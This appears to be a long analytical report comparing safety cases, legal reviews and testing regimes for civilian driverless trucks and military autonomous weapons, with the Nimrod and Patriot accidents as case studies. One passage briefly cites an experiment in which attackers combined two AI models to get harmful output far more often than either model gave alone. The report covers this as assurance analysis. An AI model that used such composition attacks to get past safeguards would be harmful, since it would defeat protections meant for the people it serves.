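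### Safety cases in British defence

The British Ministry of Defence explicitly asks for a safety case in Defence Standard 00-056, which it writes into its contracts. The 2007 edition defined this as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument for the system's safety, tied to one particular use and setting. UL 4600 later adopted nearly the same definition, so a British defence supplier and an American robotaxi company produce similar documents.

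Unlike UL 4600, British practice requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a driverless army truck already meets its collision limit, but a second type of sensor costing £3,000 would halve the remaining risk. The army would have to fit the sensor or explain in the safety case why it did not. An American freight company could stop reducing risk once it met its own target.

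A companion standard, 00-055, covers software and other programmable parts. Neither standard was a response to machine learning, and in November 2024 the ministry issued a separate policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936). It turns the ministry's 2022 ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and human understanding of the system, into duties that apply from a project's first concept to its retirement. It also requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for their use of AI. The policy does not replace the safety-case requirement, so a project with a learned component has to satisfy both.

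### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air, and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Investigators concluded that escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct beside a fuel tank. Engineers had extended the duct system in the 1970s and added in-flight refuelling in the 1980s, and each modification made such a fire more likely.

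The aircraft's manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2005 to find hazards of exactly this sort. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, in 2009 called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and didn't make the scale of this clear to the ministry. The ministry's team then classed the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ, hired as an independent adviser, supported the result without checking it properly.

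A risk matrix and a responsible authority did not help, because the authority was given the wrong risk rating. The 30 years of flights were real evidence, but many took place before the aircraft began refuelling in the air, and many safe flights can pass before a rare fire occurs. A company's record of autonomous miles could mislead an army in the same way if engineers treat it as proof of safety and look only for documents that support it.

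Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that the people operating the equipment could understand and largely write themselves. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind their authors to look for danger. The first recommendation is hard to follow in full for a learned component, because soldiers can describe how they will use a truck, but only the developer knows what was in the training images.

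### Testing against an opponent who adapts

Operational testers check whether ordinary soldiers can do their job with a system while an enemy tries to stop them. A developer might test a driverless truck's detector on recorded crossings, but in an operational test, a transport unit would run its own convoys while other soldiers played the enemy. Those soldiers could hang netting across the road or stand in front of the trucks, and once they learned that the trucks stop for anyone, they would use this to halt the convoys every day.

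These exercises are expensive, so sample sizes are small. Thirty convoys without a failure give 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in ten would fail, and only if the opponent never changes tactics. Civilian road tests can cover millions of kilometres but rarely include anyone trying to defeat the vehicle.

The main American policy on weapon autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing that gives sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The weapon must also keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request operator input.

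The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations, as well as coding errors and broken parts. A munition that mistakes an enemy's plywood decoy for a real tank has therefore failed, although SOTIF would not cover this mistake because the deception is deliberate. The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. A weapon that never fired would be safe but would not meet those objectives, whereas a civilian truck can usually stop when it is unsure.

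The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, even if they drive themselves, so a supply truck is exempt from these requirements and from the legal review. ROGUE-Fires, the missile carrier, would probably count as a semi-autonomous weapon system if its crew selects the targets. It would then need testing against an adaptive adversary, but not the senior officials' approval that autonomous weapons need.

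### Approval before development and again before fielding

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials on two occasions. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development begins, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment does so before fielding. (In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the process.)

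At the first review, the officials must verify that the weapon's design would allow commanders appropriate judgment over the use of force and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the testers have a suitable plan. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review by then. At the second review, the officials look for demonstrated results and a final legal review. They also check that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its environment, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

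The tank-hunting munition in the legal-review example would need both approvals. Its operator picks an area and a type of target, but the directive does not treat a type of tank as a specific target group. An operator-supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking an uncrewed convoy would not need these approvals, because the directive exempts the defence of autonomous vehicles against objects. It also exempts some non-lethal weapons and the defence of bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

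An approval does not cover a modified version if certain features differ substantially from those the officials approved. For the munition, the five triggers might look like this:

- Algorithms: developers retrain the recogniser on pictures of farm machines.
- Missions: the army, having bought the munition to stop attacks, starts using a new version to search for parked tanks far behind the front.
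- Environments: the new version is for farmland, and the old one was for desert.
- Targets: developers add rocket launchers to the list of objects it may attack.
- Expected countermeasures: developers prepare a version for an enemy that covers its tanks with foliage.

A modified weapon needs new approvals, before formal development and again before fielding, only if the change takes it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Whether it does depends largely on how broadly officials worded that approval. An approval for "tanks in open desert" would exclude the farmland version, while one for "armoured vehicles in any terrain" might cover it. The directive sets no limit on how much an error rate may rise.

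The rule also applies to new versions of a weapon. If the enemy starts using foliage for concealment and the developers change nothing, the directive relies on monitoring to show when the weapon needs more tests. Engineers must also retest a weapon after each later change to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. These duties are in tension with another requirement, that developers be able to reprogram the algorithms rapidly on new data, because even a team that can retrain a recogniser overnight needs time to repeat the tests.

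### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for clearer definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No new text appears to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline, though an unpublished version may exist. Congress may also intervene, since a Senate panel has approved its own rules (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to field more uncrewed systems. Vincent (2026)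 reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for a new autonomous warfare command to reach its initial capability by October 2027.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the new rules may contain. It tells agencies to adapt commercial AI where they can, which favours companies with an existing civilian product. But it tells them to ensure that no company can materially modify a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that updates its freight trucks overnight could not send the same update to military trucks without that approval. The two fleets could then run different versions, and new evidence from the civilian fleet would not necessarily apply to the military one.

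The memorandum's definition of robustness is also stricter than civilian practice. A robust system must maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", but the memorandum does not specify what level is enough. A civilian safety case is limited to an operational design domain, and outside it the developer usually argues only that the vehicle will stop safely. The memorandum separately required standard testing methods for national-security AI within 120 days, with publication "where appropriate".

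### When the system in the field is not the one that testers saw

Tests are useful only if the system behaves in the field as it did in testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked in August how far agentic AI meets this condition. Agentic systems pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own tools and sources of information, and may keep memories from one session to the next. In June, the Pentagon launched a set of AI agents for command and control, the work of directing forces.

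Richard and colleagues searched 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. They then worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions:

- Testers can divide the system's possible behaviour into classes and sample from each.
- Testers can specify its inputs in advance.
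- They know which tools and other systems it will connect to.
- Repeated trials under the same conditions are comparable.
- Test results stay valid until somebody declares a change.
- The system's objective stays fixed.
- Tests of the components are a good guide to the whole.
- A human operator can understand the system and step in before it does harm.

They conclude that agentic systems weaken all eight. In one of their scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and also moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before that attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one. In another, an agent keeps a shared picture of ships at sea and passes its own inferences on to the next officer along with actual observations. Its behaviour gradually changes as these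 accumulate, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

Testing components separately can be even more misleading. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which attackers combined two AI models. Each model alone complied with less than 3% of harmful requests, but the combination produced unsafe output 43% of the time.

Richard and colleagues find the weakness in the argument that connects evidence to claims. A programme could complete every required test and still lack a good reason to expect the system to behave the same way in the field. In safety-case terms, such weaknesses are undercutting defeaters.

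The study derives ten narrower claims and looks for methods that could support each, rather than concluding that assurance is impossible. One claim is that the agent is reliable for a single defined role. Another is that testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps the agent took, even if its final answer looks acceptable. A third is that the software blocks certain dangerous actions before they happen. The methods are immature, and some of the evidence can come only from actual use. Approval to field a system therefore becomes a continuing decision, with an expiry date for the evidence and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. The study leaves human supervision for later work.

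Their proposal for defining the limits of a role borrows from the operational design domain of automated driving. They point out that a driving domain is fairly easy to state in advance. In a military operation, the enemy keeps changing the conditions, so a similar description for a headquarters agent would be harder to write and might soon be outdated.

The study is limited to public documents, so classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps, and the researchers drew their interviewees from their own contacts. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of methods and systems and ran no experiments. They also excluded conventional machine learning, so their findings do not apply directly to a pedestrian detector that has fixed parameters and stores no information between journeys. The findings would matter if an army connected its driverless trucks to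 an agent that planned their routes and learned from each convoy.

### Five regimes compared

In the table, "approval" under the civilian standards means the developer's own decision to release a vehicle, while under the military regimes it means a decision by the state. The last row combines safety engineering with operational testing.

| | Claim to show | Evidence for a learned component | Changes that reopen approval |
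|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions pose no unreasonable risk | Results of the methods that its integrity level calls for, many of which do not fit a neural network | Changes to the system or its surroundings that affect the safety analysis, including retraining |
| SOTIF | The function poses no unreasonable risk when nothing has broken | Tests of known triggering conditions, and long drives to find unknown ones | A new sensor, function or design domain, or a hazard that appears in service |
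| UL 4600 | The whole vehicle is acceptably safe with nobody driving | An argument about data quality, missed objects and false alarms, with answers to known defeaters | A change to the vehicle or its design domain, or a performance indicator that crosses its threshold |
| Article 36 | International law permits the weapon's use, perhaps with restrictions | Error rates for each kind of object and setting, with no agreed pass mark | A modification that could matter legally |
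| Military system safety | A named authority has accepted the remaining risk, and soldiers can use the system against an opponent | Analysis and safety tests according to the criticality index, then operational tests | A new or altered hazard; for US autonomous weapons, a modified version with substantially different algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures |

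## Acceptable risk on the road and lawful harm in war

The developer of a driverless truck uses a safety case to claim that the truck poses no unreasonable risk of harm, and every injury on the road counts against that claim. An army cannot make the same claim about a weapon, because a weapon is usually meant to injure people or destroy things. It must instead show that soldiers can direct the weapon at lawful targets, and that someone can judge before each attack whether the expected harm to civilians is lawful.

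### Whose risk counts

| | Road safety case | Military system safety | International humanitarian law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aboard or operating the system | Count | Count | Count only indirectly, when commanders decide which precautions are feasible |
| Civilians nearby | Count, as road users | Count, explicitly since 2023 | Count, but the law tolerates incidental harm that is not excessive |
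| Enemy combatants | Do not appear | Do not count when the weapon hits them as intended | Have limited protection, mainly against needless suffering and against attack once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight |

Because of these differences, a weapon can do well in a legal review and badly in a safety assessment, or the reverse. Backstrom and Henderson, an automotive engineer and a military lawyer, observe in *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) that friendly fire is not, strictly speaking, a concern of international humanitarian law. A missile that sometimes turned back on the soldiers who launched it could therefore pass much of its legal review and fail its safety assessment badly. A munition might also be very safe to store, carry and launch but fail legal review because it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

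Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats lawfulness and risk separately. He assumes that an autonomous weapon can be lawful in at least some situations, such as attacks on military vehicles where no civilians are present, and then examines how dangerous it would be if it failed. Much of that analysis would be familiar to a car developer, but car developers have no experience with systems that are permitted to harm people deliberately.

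### The argument against transferring the conclusion

The case for keeping the two conclusions separate has three premises:

1. A road safety case judges risk in aggregate, for example by collisions per million kilometres across a fleet.
2. International humanitarian law judges attacks one at a time, by what the people deciding on each attack knew and expected.
3. A rate across many attacks does not determine whether any one of them was lawful.

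If all three are true, no failure rate, however low, can establish that a weapon's attacks will be lawful.

Acceptable risk on the road depends on how a vehicle behaves as well as how often it collides. A truck that met its collision limit while running red lights would not be acceptable, and the new UN regulations compare automated vehicles with a competent and careful driver, which is partly a standard of conduct. Even so, before the truck's first journey, a developer can settle most of the question of whether the remaining risk is reasonable, and nobody has to decide it again at each junction.

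Commanders have to make a new decision before each attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that a human always decides to launch a weapon, even if software later selects the target, and that the same human must determine whether the attack is lawful. Backstrom and Henderson list six steps: collect information about the target, analyse whether it is lawful, take precautions against incidental harm, assess proportionality, direct the weapon at the target, and keep watching in case the attack has to be called off. A recogniser's error rate helps with identifying and hitting the target, but it contributes little to the proportionality assessment, which Backstrom and Henderson describe as "somewhat subjective" and likely to differ from person to person.

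A weapon's error rate does not by itself determine whether an attack is lawful. Even a perfect recogniser could not make it lawful to attack the tank parked against the clinic wall. If a munition goes astray in one attack out of five, but its commander uses it only against warships on an empty sea, those attacks may all be lawful.

Judges once used a fixed margin of error to infer that shelling was unlawful. In August 1995, artillery under the Croatian general Ante Gotovina shelled four towns. Trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) accepted that gunners had aimed at a legitimate target if the shell landed within 200 metres of it, and treated impacts farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. On appeal, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* (2012) rejected this standard because no evidence supported it. One expert had explained that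 accuracy depends on factors such as wind speed and air temperature, and his own estimates were for a shorter range than that of the Croatian guns. A majority of the appeal judges also could not rule out that the gunners had been firing at moving military vehicles, and held that without the 200-metre standard the remaining evidence was too weak to show that the shelling was unlawful. Two judges dissented on both points.

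This judgment supports the argument less than it seems to. The judges rejected a margin of error that nobody had justified, but they did not hold that a well-founded one would be irrelevant. A criminal court also needs stronger proof than a state reviewing a weapon does.

### Where reliability does affect lawfulness

Using a sufficiently unreliable weapon can be unlawful, whatever the commander intends. In May 1995, Orkan rockets struck Zagreb, killing and wounding civilians. The ICTY's *Rule 61 Decision* sets out the charge that Milan Martić, a leader of Croatia's rebel Serbs, knowingly ordered the attack. When trial judges convicted him in 2007, a central finding was that the unguided rocket could not hit a specific target from the distance at which his forces had fired it. The peace organisation PAX likewise calls the launcher "unsuitable for use in a populated area" in *Unacceptable Risk*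 (2015).

Reliability also affects which precautions a commander has to take. If tests show that a recogniser confuses farm machines with tanks, the commander can wait until the harvest is over, choose another weapon or have someone check each target. A commander without those results might not know that such precautions were needed.

The argument against transfer is right that a low failure rate cannot make an attack lawful, but a high rate can still be enough to make one unlawful. Legal reviewers use test results mainly to rule out weapons and uses, whereas a developer of driverless trucks uses the same kind of result to support the conclusion that the truck is safe enough to release.

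Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would give test results a larger role. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes requiring proof that autonomous weapons are significantly better than humans, in similar circumstances, at identifying targets and respecting the rules of engagement. She compares them with driverless cars and adds that nobody has worked out how to certify either. Her human benchmark is not high. In 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 human errors in the accident. Such mistakes continue. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that an American pilot had to eject on 4 December after another US aircraft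 wrongly targeted the jet. The investigation is still under way.

If a weapon made fewer mistakes than a pilot, a commander would have good reason to prefer it, including a legal one, since the required precautions include choosing the means of attack that spares civilians. But an attack can be unlawful even if the pilot has an excellent record or the weapon is excellent. In Cummings's scheme, a senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate and under what conditions, and testing establishes only whether the weapon can find it. The civilian comparison with human performance therefore applies to the weapon's target recognition, but a person must still judge whether the attack is lawful.

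### One recogniser and two base rates

Even for the narrower question of recognition, the sensitivity and specificity figures in a test report can be misleading. Sensitivity is the share of military vehicles that the recogniser correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of civilian vehicles that it correctly classifies as not military. Suppose the recogniser has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, as for the tank-hunting munition in the legal-review example, and it classifies 1,000 vehicles.

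| Military vehicles among the 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% of 10 = 9.5 | 1% of 990 = 9.9 | 9.9 / 19.4 = 51% |
| 100 | 95% of 100 = 95 | 1% of 900 = 9 | 9 / 104 = 9% |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in both rows, but the number of correct alarms falls by a factor of ten when military vehicles are rare. Testing the recogniser alone cannot measure the proportion of military vehicles, called the base rate.

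When only 10 vehicles are military, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09% to bring the share of alarms that are wrong down to 9%. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, they would have to test about 3,300 civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

A second check may be easier. Suppose an operator looks at a video image after each alarm and rejects 90% of the false alarms but also 5% of the correct ones. That leaves about one false alarm for every nine correct ones, so about 10% of the approved attacks would be wrong instead of 51%. An army that knew about the 51% and had the time and the radio link for such a check would find it hard to argue that the precaution was not feasible.

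Knowledge of the base rate can also affect criminal responsibility. Massingham and McKenzie explain in *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial* that the International Criminal Court generally has to establish that the accused intended a prohibited consequence or knew that it was virtually certain. Recklessness is not enough. They expect weapons review records, which include failure rates, to help show what a commander knew. A 51% chance that a single munition will hit a civilian vehicle is far from virtual certainty. But if a commander launches ten of these munitions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is about 99.9%. It is uncertain whether judges would add attacks together in this way, but a commander who knew the failure rate could not claim that the outcome was a surprise.

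### What each error costs

Suppose a truck's pedestrian detector has the same sensitivity and specificity, and 10 of the 1,000 objects it examines beside the road are people. On average, it produces the same 9.9 false alarms and misses 0.5 people.

| | Truck's pedestrian detector | Munition's tank recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The truck brakes for a rubbish bag, which causes delay and a small risk of a rear-end collision | The munition attacks a civilian vehicle |
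| Miss | The truck may hit a person | A tank survives and may fire on friendly troops |

For the truck, a 5% miss rate is alarming, while ten needless slowdowns are mostly a nuisance. False alarms are the more serious error for the munition because they kill civilians, whereas misses make it less effective militarily.

Lowering the recogniser's confidence threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The truck's developers might lower it until sensitivity is 99.9% and specificity is 90%. This would produce 99 false alarms per 1,000 objects, which could be tolerable if the truck responds by slowing slightly while it checks again. If a munition with the same settings searched for 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, about 91% of its attacks would be on vehicles that aren't tanks.

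The choice of threshold therefore reflects a judgement about which errors matter more. The army could raise the threshold, but the civilian test results apply to the old setting. At the higher setting, the detector would miss more people than the highway safety case claims.

Defensive weapons are more like the truck. If a missile battery fails to recognise an incoming missile, soldiers on its own side may die, so its designers have reason to accept false alarms. But when many friendly aircraft are nearby, a false alarm can lead the battery to shoot one down and kill its crew.

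### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very improbable failures could lead to a loss.

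The board's figures support two different error rates. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which is the rate a pilot would want when judging the danger of a single flight. If those two shootdowns are counted together with the nine missile engagements, 18% of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to believe an alarm would need something closer to this second rate. The board nevertheless called the missile defence as a whole a "substantial success", and judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

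The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Tornado became a target. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Engineers had based the classification criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. A fault had probably cut the power to the transponder that should have identified it as friendly. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms.

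In SOTIF terms, the classification software's broad criteria were a functional insufficiency, and a descending aircraft with a dead transponder was the triggering condition. Nobody at the time would have found a fault in the software. The criteria were programmed rather than learned, so this kind of base-rate problem can occur without a neural network.

Analysts disagree about where the main fault lay. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, introduces an analysis by the Army psychologist John Hawley by saying that human and machine failures combined in complex ways. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on the disconnect between Army users and the contractors who wrote the software. The British findings fit both accounts, since the criteria came from development and the training came from the Army. The Defense Science Board recommended better identification equipment and more control for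 operators. It also accepted that largely automatic operation would be necessary in a heavy missile attack, so an army needs a forecast of the base rate to choose the right amount of automation.

The two losses were safety failures and raised no question of distinction, because the victims were on the same side. The same kind of mistake becomes a legal matter when the aircraft is civilian, as in 1988, when the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.

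### Stopping, aborting and holding fire

A safety case for a driverless vehicle usually relies on a safe state, a condition the vehicle can enter when something goes wrong. For a car, that normally means stopping, preferably out of traffic. Stopping still carries some risk, but it limits the harm and gives people time to help.

A weapon can have an equivalent fallback. The circling munition could abandon its dive and climb away, but it would still have to come down somewhere with a live warhead. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and in some defensive systems they can cancel or suspend an attack. Such a fallback works only if a person or a system notices the error before impact.

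A delay in correcting an error matters more for a weapon than for a road vehicle. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a human operator can correct it. A truck that hits something will probably stop, or at least attract attention. An autonomous weapon that starts misidentifying targets could continue until it runs out of ammunition, and others with the same software could make the same mistake at the same time. A weapon's safety case therefore has to show that only a limited number of attacks can follow an undetected error, perhaps because the weapon needs fresh approval after each one.

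An air-defence battery has no single action that is safe in every case, because holding fire protects whoever is being targeted but can endanger the people operating the weapon. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the aircraft had instead been the anti-radiation missile the system had mistaken it for, waiting could have killed the crew.

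Even an unarmed military truck can face the same difficulty. Suppose that a needless stop has a one in 100,000 chance of killing somebody on a highway and a one in 50 chance of killing a crew member in an ambush, and that driving into a person is fatal half the time. An engineer who only minimised expected deaths would have the truck stop on the highway whenever the chance that a shape ahead was a person exceeded one in 50,000. In the ambush, the threshold would be one in 25. A truck that kept its highway threshold in the ambush would stop for shapes that were almost certainly not people. These numbers are invented, and the calculation counts the crew and a stranger in the road equally, which not everyone would accept.

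The developer could give the crew a switch that overrides the automatic stop. But many claims in the highway safety case rely on that stop, and each would need a new argument for when the switch is on.

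## Whether test evidence holds in new conditions and against an opponent

An army that buys a driverless truck usually also gets its driving record, which gives the hours driven and shows few or no serious accidents. That record is some evidence of safety, and simple arithmetic shows how much of it still applies on a supply route, where some of the people the truck meets may want it to fail.

### What driving without a failure proves

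Suppose a truck makes n independent trips, each with the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance that no trip fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trips without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on each trip is below about 3 in 1,000.

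The rule works equally well for hours or miles. It gives a ceiling, and the true rate may be far lower.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show that it is no worse, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

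| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the fleet is no worse than human drivers, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That the fleet is better, if it is in fact 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

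The second row allows for failures. The relative margin of error on a count of x events is about 1.96/√x, so estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row shows the miles a fleet that is 20% better than human drivers would need to have an 80% chance of proving it, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. A fleet that is 5% better would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety through test driving alone.

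These figures assume that the conditions stay the same. An engineer on a safety mailing list read the RAND graph as requiring only about a million miles for crashes. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the fleet must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Coley, Fulker and McConachie (2019), in *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing*, argue that 8.8 billion miles of spacious, well-marked motorway would not show that a car can cope with a crowded city.

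### The same software with a different operational profile

A vehicle's overall failure rate is an average over the situations it meets. If it spends a share w₁ of its time in one situation, where it fails at rate r₁, a share w₂ in another, where it fails at rate r₂, and so on, then:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The shares make up the operational profile. A new user with a different profile can have a different overall failure rate even if the software stays the same, as with the day and night fleets. The table uses invented numbers to compare a freight company and an army that run the same truck. Rates are in failures per 1,000 hours.

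| Situation | Failure rate | Freight company: share of time | Contribution | Army: share of time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear roads | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 | 30% | 0.003 |
| Dust | 0.1 | 9% | 0.009 | 30% | 0.030 |
| Off-road at night | 2 | 1% | 0.020 | 40% | 0.800 |
| Overall | | | 0.038 | | 0.833 |

The army's failure rate is about 22 times the company's. The company can expect a failure about every 26,000 hours of driving, and the army about every 1,200 hours.

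The company probably wouldn't see this in its record. The truck spends only 10 of its 1,000 freight hours off-road at night, and there is a 98% chance that nothing goes wrong in them. If all 1,000 hours pass without a failure, the 3/n rule puts the overall failure rate below 3 per 1,000 hours. For off-road driving at night, n is only 10, so the upper limit is 0.3 failures an hour, or 300 per 1,000 hours, which is 150 times the true rate and too high to be useful for planning.

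The same record supports a much weaker claim about the army's use. The freight company spends 1% of its time driving off-road at night, so a truck that failed 300 times per 1,000 hours there and never failed anywhere else would still meet the company's ceiling of 3 failures per 1,000 hours. The army spends 40% of its time in those conditions and would see 120. The ceiling therefore rises by a factor of 40, the ratio of the army's share to the company's. In general, it rises by the largest such ratio for any situation. If the army also drives through smoke screens, which the freight company never meets, the ratio is infinite and the record sets no ceiling.

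Targeted testing takes far fewer driving hours than collecting more freight data. To lower the ceiling on the failure rate for night driving off-road to 3 per 1,000 hours, the army needs 1,000 failure-free hours of such driving. It can drive those hours itself or wait for the freight company to accumulate them over 100,000 hours of ordinary work.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds the operational profile into a safety argument for learned components. The team, which included two researchers from the British defence laboratory Dstl, estimates the probability that a classifier gets an input wrong, weighting each kind of input by how often it occurs in use. The estimate also draws on tests of whether small changes to an input alter the classifier's answer. The team tried the method on simulated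 underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They note that engineers have long tested conventional software against its operational profile but have barely begun to do so for learned components.

The individual failure rates can change too. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. As its developers adjust the software to do better in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical scenes. Dual-use software faces the same risk. A developer who spends two years refining a truck's software for Texas highways may raise its failure rate on mountain tracks, and nobody will notice until the truck is tested there.

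### An opponent who picks the conditions

So far, the army's operational profile has been a forecast of its own plans. But an opponent who learns that the trucks fail most often off-road at night can block the road and attack after dark. If this works every time, the trucks always operate in their worst conditions and fail 2 times per 1,000 hours, about 53 times the freight company's rate. If it works half of the time and the army otherwise keeps to its plans, the rate is about 1.4 per 1,000 hours. The overall rate gets closer to the worst one as the opponent gains more control over the conditions the trucks operate in.

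An opponent also changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose the developers can either eliminate every failure on clear roads and in dust, or halve the failures off-road at night.

| Failures per 1,000 hours | Freight company | Army, following its own plans | Army, if the opponent picks the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.038 | 0.833 | 2 |
| No failures on clear roads or in dust | 0.020 | 0.800 | 2 |
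| Half as many failures off-road at night | 0.028 | 0.433 | 1 |

The freight company should choose the first improvement, and the army should choose the second. A developer that sells mainly to freight companies will work on what they need, so each update the army receives may improve the truck's average performance without making it any harder to attack.

The 3/n rule also fails because it assumes independent trials, and an opponent who stops one truck will use the same trick on the next. The opponent can also create situations that nobody has listed. Coley and colleagues call the civilian road a "relatively benign environment", despite its erratic drivers, and say that defence simulations must model opposing forces and their tactics. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires tests against adaptive adversaries for the same reason.

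### Crashes that designers had not foreseen

Even without an opponent, some failures will occur in situations the developers didn't list. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) shows how many such failures there can be. Missy Cummings, the former Navy pilot who wants autonomous weapons to pass a human benchmark, used reports that companies must file with NHTSA to sort California's 2023 self-driving car crashes into four categories.

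| Category | Share of crashes | Did designers foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | No |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | No |
| Missed detections | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistakes | 7% | Yes |

In the largest category, the car brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle and is hit by the vehicle behind. The cause is usually uncertain, though Cummings mentions shadows and low sun as possible causes. She finds the 50% worrying because human drivers are struck from behind in only about 30% of their crashes.

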